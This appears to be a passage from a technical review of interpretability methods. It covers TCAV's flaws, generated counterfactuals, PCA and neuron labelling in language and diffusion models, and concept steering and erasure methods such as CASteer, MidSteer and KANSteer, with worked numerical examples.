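Goyal and colleagues say that TCAV exaggerates the object's importance, but a TCAV score doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a score of 0.72 is compatible with a small one. Ranking the four networks by score also gives the right order. The result for the bars is stronger evidence against TCAV, because the score was 1.0 when the true effect was zero, and no interpretation of the score makes those consistent.

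### Generated counterfactuals

The estimates in the table rely on a generator to supply the pictures that the dataset lacks. Goyal and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder and a generator trained together. The generator takes a latent vector, a category label and a concept label. Switching the concept label while keeping the other two inputs fixed gives two pictures that should differ only in the concept. The classifier scores both pictures, and the estimated effect is the average difference in score over many latent vectors.

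They also tried encoding a real picture and regenerating it with the concept switched, which lets researchers study particular pictures, such as those the classifier gets wrong. This method was less accurate for the bathrooms and showers, where it gave roughly half the true effect in three of the four cases.

The generator learns from the same pictures as the classifier, so it can pick up the same associations. If bicycles usually appear with cars, it may draw a car whenever it is given the label "bicycle", and the estimated effect of "bicycle" will then include the effect of the car. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and suggest two checks. Switching the category label should have a large effect, and on colored handwritten digits the effect was 0.152, out of a possible 0.2 or so. Switching a meaningless label assigned at random should have no effect, and on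 the same digits the effect was 0.003. A generator that fails either check is probably unreliable, but a generator that adds cars to its pictures of bicycles could still pass both.

An unwanted car in a generated street scene is at least visible, so people can label it, as they labeled side effects in the faces that Balakrishnan and colleagues generated.

A generator must also be able to generate the missing combinations. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that random samples from StyleGAN2 were mostly Caucasian-looking faces, as were its training photographs. They used labels from human annotators to steer sampling towards other parts of the latent space, which partly corrected the imbalance.

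## Do the methods carry over to diffusion and language models?

Parts of all three methods carry over, but neither kind of model has one compact latent vector to work on. A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture is left. During training, the algorithm mixes a real image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

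and the network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from the mixture $x_t$, the step number $t$ and the caption. The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so a high $t$ means mostly noise. The starting noise is as large as the picture (or a compressed version of it), the caption enters separately, and the network runs again at every step with new activations. No short list of numbers determines the result.

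A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability based on the tokens so far, so the probability of a whole text is

$$p(x) = \prod_t p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The program picks a token, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Inside the model, each token has its own vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. With one vector per token at each layer, a text of 200 tokens in a model with 36 layers has 7,200 vectors, and none of them determines the text by itself.

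### Running PCA on activations

Applying PCA to a diffusion model's starting noise would give arbitrary components, because the noise is isotropic, like BigGAN's random input. Researchers therefore look for directions inside the network. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, which shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. The coarsest layer, the bottleneck, is the closest thing such a model has to a latent vector. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit Kwon and colleagues with showing that this layer is largely linear, so that scaling a single vector changes an attribute gradually. As in GANSpace, a person still has to name any directions found without labels.

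Butt and colleagues also use PCA, but they choose the names first. For each concept, they write five prompts that differ in only one phrase. For hair, the phrases are straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. For aging, they run from preteen to elderly. They generate a picture from each prompt with the same starting noise and record what one block of the diffusion model FLUX.1 adds to the running activations. FLUX.1 is a stack of transformer blocks, and they chose the one with the most influence on these attributes. For a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, that block outputs 4,096 vectors of 3,072 numbers each, or about 12.6 million numbers, compared with 512 in StyleGAN's $w$.

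Ordinary PCA on these activations would probably find differences in layout and background before anything about hair. To prevent this, Butt and colleagues treat the activation for stage $k$ as

$$x_k \approx b + \gamma(t_k)$$

where $b$ is the content that the five pictures share and $\gamma(t_k)$ depends on the stage. Subtracting the average over the five pictures cancels $b$, so PCA sees mainly the changes that the prompts cause.

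If the model represented hair curliness as a direction, the five stages would lie on a straight line. But for the concepts examined, the middle stages lay off the line between the two extremes.

A bend like this changes what a principal component means. Suppose a concept has five stages with the activations (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), on the curve $(t, t^2)$. The variance is 2 along the first axis and 2.8 along the second, and the covariance is zero, so the first principal component is the second axis. Both extremes have the value 4 on it, and the middle stage has the value 0. Moving the middle stage along this component would turn it into something extreme, while the second component, which is the first axis, would put the stages in order. PCA would therefore split one concept into two directions, neither of which should be named after the whole concept.

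Some of the bend may come from the prompts rather than the concept. The model may associate "elderly" with different clothes and rooms than "preteen", and if each age has its own associations, the path will bend even if the model represents age itself as a straight line.

### Does a neuron have one job?

Most of the recent work on single units concerns neurons in the MLP layers of language models. A neuron computes one number from a token's residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result back to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. So every neuron is also a direction, but in the residual stream rather than in its own layer.

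In the earlier view, neurons are the wrong thing to label. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in Anthropic's small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability that year, and in a separate OpenAI project, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. For example, a layer with two neurons can hold three concepts at angles of 120 degrees. Each neuron then takes part in more than one concept, and fully activating one concept gives a reading of −0.5 for each of the others. Linsefors (2026) argues, without measurements, in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that using superposition everywhere would cause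 too much of this interference, and that the residual stream needs the extra room much more than the neurons do. If so, single neurons would be a good place to look for labels, but labelling concepts in the residual stream would still require directions.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary measurements from an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

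These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job that branched out, but a person who saw only the final responses might well call them unrelated. The figures also depend on whether weak activations count. A "Titanic" neuron responds strongly to text about the ship, but weakly to topics such as other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and asks readers to treat the percentage as a rough indication.

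The essay also reports on an image classifier, InceptionV1, in which almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same network size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. This suggests that some of the mixing of concepts in older networks came from their design, which may also be true of the GANs studied in 2018.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper, tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, the experts. They ran two kinds of test:

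- They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.
- They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, when the alternatives were random text.

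The second test is fairly easy because it uses random text. Hardly any random passages mention an American state, so the description "American states" would do nearly as well as "Colorado" for a neuron that fires only on Colorado. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these values in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues also wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Some neurons are still polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, and the descriptions work best for the strongest activations.

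inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the figures on weak activations come from a single model. The reply tests 23 open models and asks how many neurons each must keep per token if its loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it must keep rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons once one counts an expert that is always on, which they had left untouched.

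This objection doesn't dispute the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. The two sides are measuring different things, because even if every neuron had a perfectly clear label, explaining one predicted word might still take hundreds of thousands of labels. Bau and colleagues could remove half of the tree area from images of churches with 20 units, but the numbers for language models give no reason to expect that so few would be enough there.

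In the companion to their work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off or moved the neurons' outputs to other layers, and looked at what each neuron contributes. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

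These results are compatible with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated texts, because a neuron can do so and still add the same word each time, as the "John" neuron does.

Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by both their inputs and their outputs, and found that the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. All these tests concern language models and image classifiers, so they leave open whether a diffusion model's neurons are as easy to name.

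### Subtracting a concept while the picture forms

Concept vectors carry over most directly, because steering needs only some activations to add a vector to. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, use steering to keep unwanted content, such as nudity or a particular cartoon character, out of a diffusion model's pictures. They work on the cross-attention layers, which carry information from the prompt to each patch of the picture. The procedure is:

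1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man".
2. Generate pictures from both and save the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step, averaged over the patches.
3. For each layer and step, subtract the average without the concept from the average with it, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives the steering vector $s$.
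4. While generating a new picture, change each patch's output $c$ to

$$c' = c - \max(\beta\,(s \cdot c),\, 0)\; s$$

A model with 16 such layers and 50 steps would need 800 vectors for one concept. Each vector is a difference of means, so computing it doesn't require training a classifier.

The dot product $s \cdot c$ estimates how much of the concept a patch contains, and $\beta$ sets how much of it to remove. Suppose $s$ is (0.6, 0.8), $\beta$ is 1 and a patch has the output (2, 1). The dot product is 2, so the method subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a dot product of zero with $s$. A patch with the output (−1, 0) has a dot product of −0.6. The maximum in the formula keeps this patch unchanged, because subtracting a negative multiple of $s$ would push it towards the concept.

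A fixed step large enough to remove the anger from "a furious man" could distort "an angry man", which contains less of it. Subtracting in proportion avoids this and also makes the edit local. With a vector for Snoopy, the dot products in one layer were high only at the patches that became Snoopy, even at the first denoising step. They stayed low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu and of a dog. A map of these dot products could be scored against a segmentation model, as GAN Dissection does with a unit's feature map.

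Gaintseva and colleagues report that their method erases concepts better than earlier methods in several diffusion models, and affects unrelated content less. But it can remove only what the dot product detects. If a concept has another representation that the example prompts never produced, the model can still draw it.

### Measuring with one vector and removing with another

Subtraction can also change things it should leave alone. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, look for the smallest change that removes a concept. They build on LEACE, an existing method that changes activations $x$ as little as possible while leaving them with no linear relation to the concept's label $C$:

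$$\min_{A,b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|Ax + b - x\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(Ax + b,\, C) = 0$$

They prove that removing all of $s \cdot c$, as in the example above but without the maximum, is the best solution if the activations have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and no correlations. Real activations are correlated. For a single concept, the general solution simplifies to

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot m}\; m, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} m$$

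where $m$ is the difference of means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations. The vector $w$ has the same direction as a least-squares classifier's. So the best edit measures the concept with the classifier's vector and removes it along the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues recommended the same division of labor, and here it follows from asking for the smallest change.

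The stripes example from the previous section shows the benefit. There, $m$ is (1, 0), $w$ points along (1, −0.8), and bright pictures tend to have a higher first activation. Suppose a bright picture has activations of (0.8, 1), measured from the average. Its brightness fully accounts for the 0.8, so the general solution computes 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 and changes nothing, while plain subtraction removes the 0.8. If half of the pictures have stripes, both methods remove the linear relation completely, but the average squared change is 1.25 with plain subtraction and 0.61 with the general solution.

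Replacing a concept is harder than removing it. Subtracting twice the dot product reflects an activation, so a patch with a reading of 2 ends up with −2. The reflection works in both directions, so if the vector contrasts dogs with cats, dogs become cats and cats become dogs. The reflection also assumes that every picture shows one or the other. MidSteer drops this assumption and looks for a change in one direction only. Gaintseva and colleagues report that it switches concepts more reliably than ordinary steering in both diffusion and language models, with fewer side effects.

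### Halfway between straight and coily hair

A slider needs intermediate stages, while removing a concept completely does not. A straight line can miss those stages even when both its ends are right. If the stages lie on the curve $(t, t^2)$, the straight line from (−2, 4) to (2, 4) has its midpoint at (0, 4), but the middle stage is at (0, 0). When Butt and colleagues moved FLUX.1's activations along a straight line, the picture kept its starting attribute for a while and then jumped to the target.

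Their alternative, KANSteer, fits a curve $\gamma$ through all five stages, together with a function $e$ that estimates how far along the curve an activation already is. Steering by an amount $\alpha$ then adds

$$\gamma(e(x) + \alpha) - \gamma(e(x))$$

The added vector is the same everywhere if the curve is a straight line, as in ordinary steering, but depends on the starting point if the curve bends. In the toy example, moving one stage forward adds (1, −3) from $t = -2$ and (1, 3) from $t = 1$.

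They fitted the curves on 800 starting noises with one-step generation, giving the straight-line method the same examples:

| FLUX.1-schnell, one step | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---:|---:|
| Directional CLIP score (higher is better) | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| FID (lower is better) | 47.9 | 28.6 |

The directional CLIP score measures whether the picture changes in the same way as the text. The curve also did better, without refitting, when the model used four steps and in a version of FLUX.1 that uses many more. The curves also extrapolated better than straight lines to later stages that Butt and colleagues had held back. This is stronger evidence than a close fit to the examples, which a more flexible method should achieve anyway.

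Choi and colleagues found something similar in StyleGAN, where the best directions differ from place to place in W space. Butt and colleagues cite an example from language models in which the days of the week form a circle, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. A linear classifier can still identify each day, and TCAV would not reveal a problem with the vectors.

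A curve asks more of the user, who has to name five stages in order and not just two extremes.

### Vectors that steer both text and pictures

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* tests whether a vector for "happy" derived only from sentences also makes generated pictures happier. It uses three models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which generate images the way language models generate text, one token at a time, and use the same weights for both.

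For each of eight concepts, the researchers made 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and 100 pairs of images edited in opposite directions. They averaged the difference in activations within the pairs to get one vector from text and one from images. They then added each vector to a range of layers while the model generated text or images from 20 neutral prompts, and a judge model compared the steered and unsteered outputs to determine which showed more of the concept. The success rate from these comparisons, averaged over steering strengths, is a score between 0 and 1. Recovery is the score of the vector transferred from the other medium divided by the score of the medium's own vector.

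In UniAR, vectors from text recovered 84% of the effect on images, and vectors from images recovered 74% of the effect on text. The other two models look even better on images, but the scores behind the ratios change the picture:

| Model | Score of image vectors on images | Recovery by text vectors |
|---|---:|---:|
| UniAR | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Emu3.5 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| Liquid | 0.43 | 1.20 |

Multiplying the columns gives the text vectors a score of roughly 0.7 in UniAR and 0.5 in the other two. The recoveries above 1 are therefore due more to weak image vectors than to strong transfer, as the paper also suggests. Random guessing would give a score of 0.5, though the judge could also answer "tie", which counts as a failure.

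Some concepts transferred much better than others. Emotion had a mean recovery of 0.95 in both directions. Size had a recovery of 1.12 from text to images but only 0.32 from images to text. Left and right failed in most settings, even without transfer, possibly because the method averages over all the tokens of an image to get its vector, which discards where things are.

The vectors also had effects that their names don't cover. A vector for formal rather than colloquial language put people in more formal clothes, so "formal" is a better label than "formal language". A vector for low image resolution made the model write shorter texts and express uncertainty. Nobody would have chosen the label "uncertain" from the image pairs, because this effect appeared only when the vector was tested on text. The judge is asked only about the concept that the user named, so its answers don't reveal these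 other effects.

### When no vector reaches the target

A failed edit can mean that the user has the wrong vector or that the model can't produce the target, as with GANSpace's masculine child. Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, separate these cases by controlling what a model learns. They trained small diffusion models on pictures of one colored shape in front of another, with captions such as "a blue circle behind a red triangle". There were three shapes and three colors, and the two shapes in a picture always had different colors, which gives 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 combinations. The balanced dataset had 1,000 pictures of each combination.

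They define reachability as the share of generated pictures that show the whole target combination. To give steering its best chance, they don't take a difference of means. They keep the model fixed and adjust the vector $v$ itself until it helps the model predict the noise in pictures of the target, while the prompt $y_s$ describes something else:

$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\, t,\, y_s,\, v)\|^2$$

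Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. They tried adding the vector to the encoded prompt and to the U-Net's bottleneck, and damaged the training data in three ways:

- They made a concept rare. Reachability rose steeply once the number of pictures with the concept passed a low threshold, which was about the same for different concepts.
- They tied two concepts together, so that one never appeared without the other, and then gradually added pictures that showed only one.
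- They left a concept out of the captions. The models could then no longer separate it from other concepts, and steering did not reach it effectively.

Prompts stopped working well after even minor damage, while steering often still reached the target. Some concepts were reachable from only one of the two places where the vector was added. The researchers checked the main conclusions on Stable Diffusion and on photographs of celebrities.

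A prompt that fails is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a concept, and so is a vector that fails in one place. The result for captions is more surprising, because the pictures still showed the concept. Whether a concept could be steered separately in these diffusion models depended partly on whether the captions mentioned it, although Härkönen and colleagues could find directions for attributes nobody had named in a GAN without captions.

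A successful vector here supports a narrower claim than a TCAV vector or an InterFaceGAN boundary does. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fit each vector to one complete combination, such as a blue circle behind a red triangle. If the vector works, the model can draw that combination, but it may not have a direction for "red" that works on any shape.
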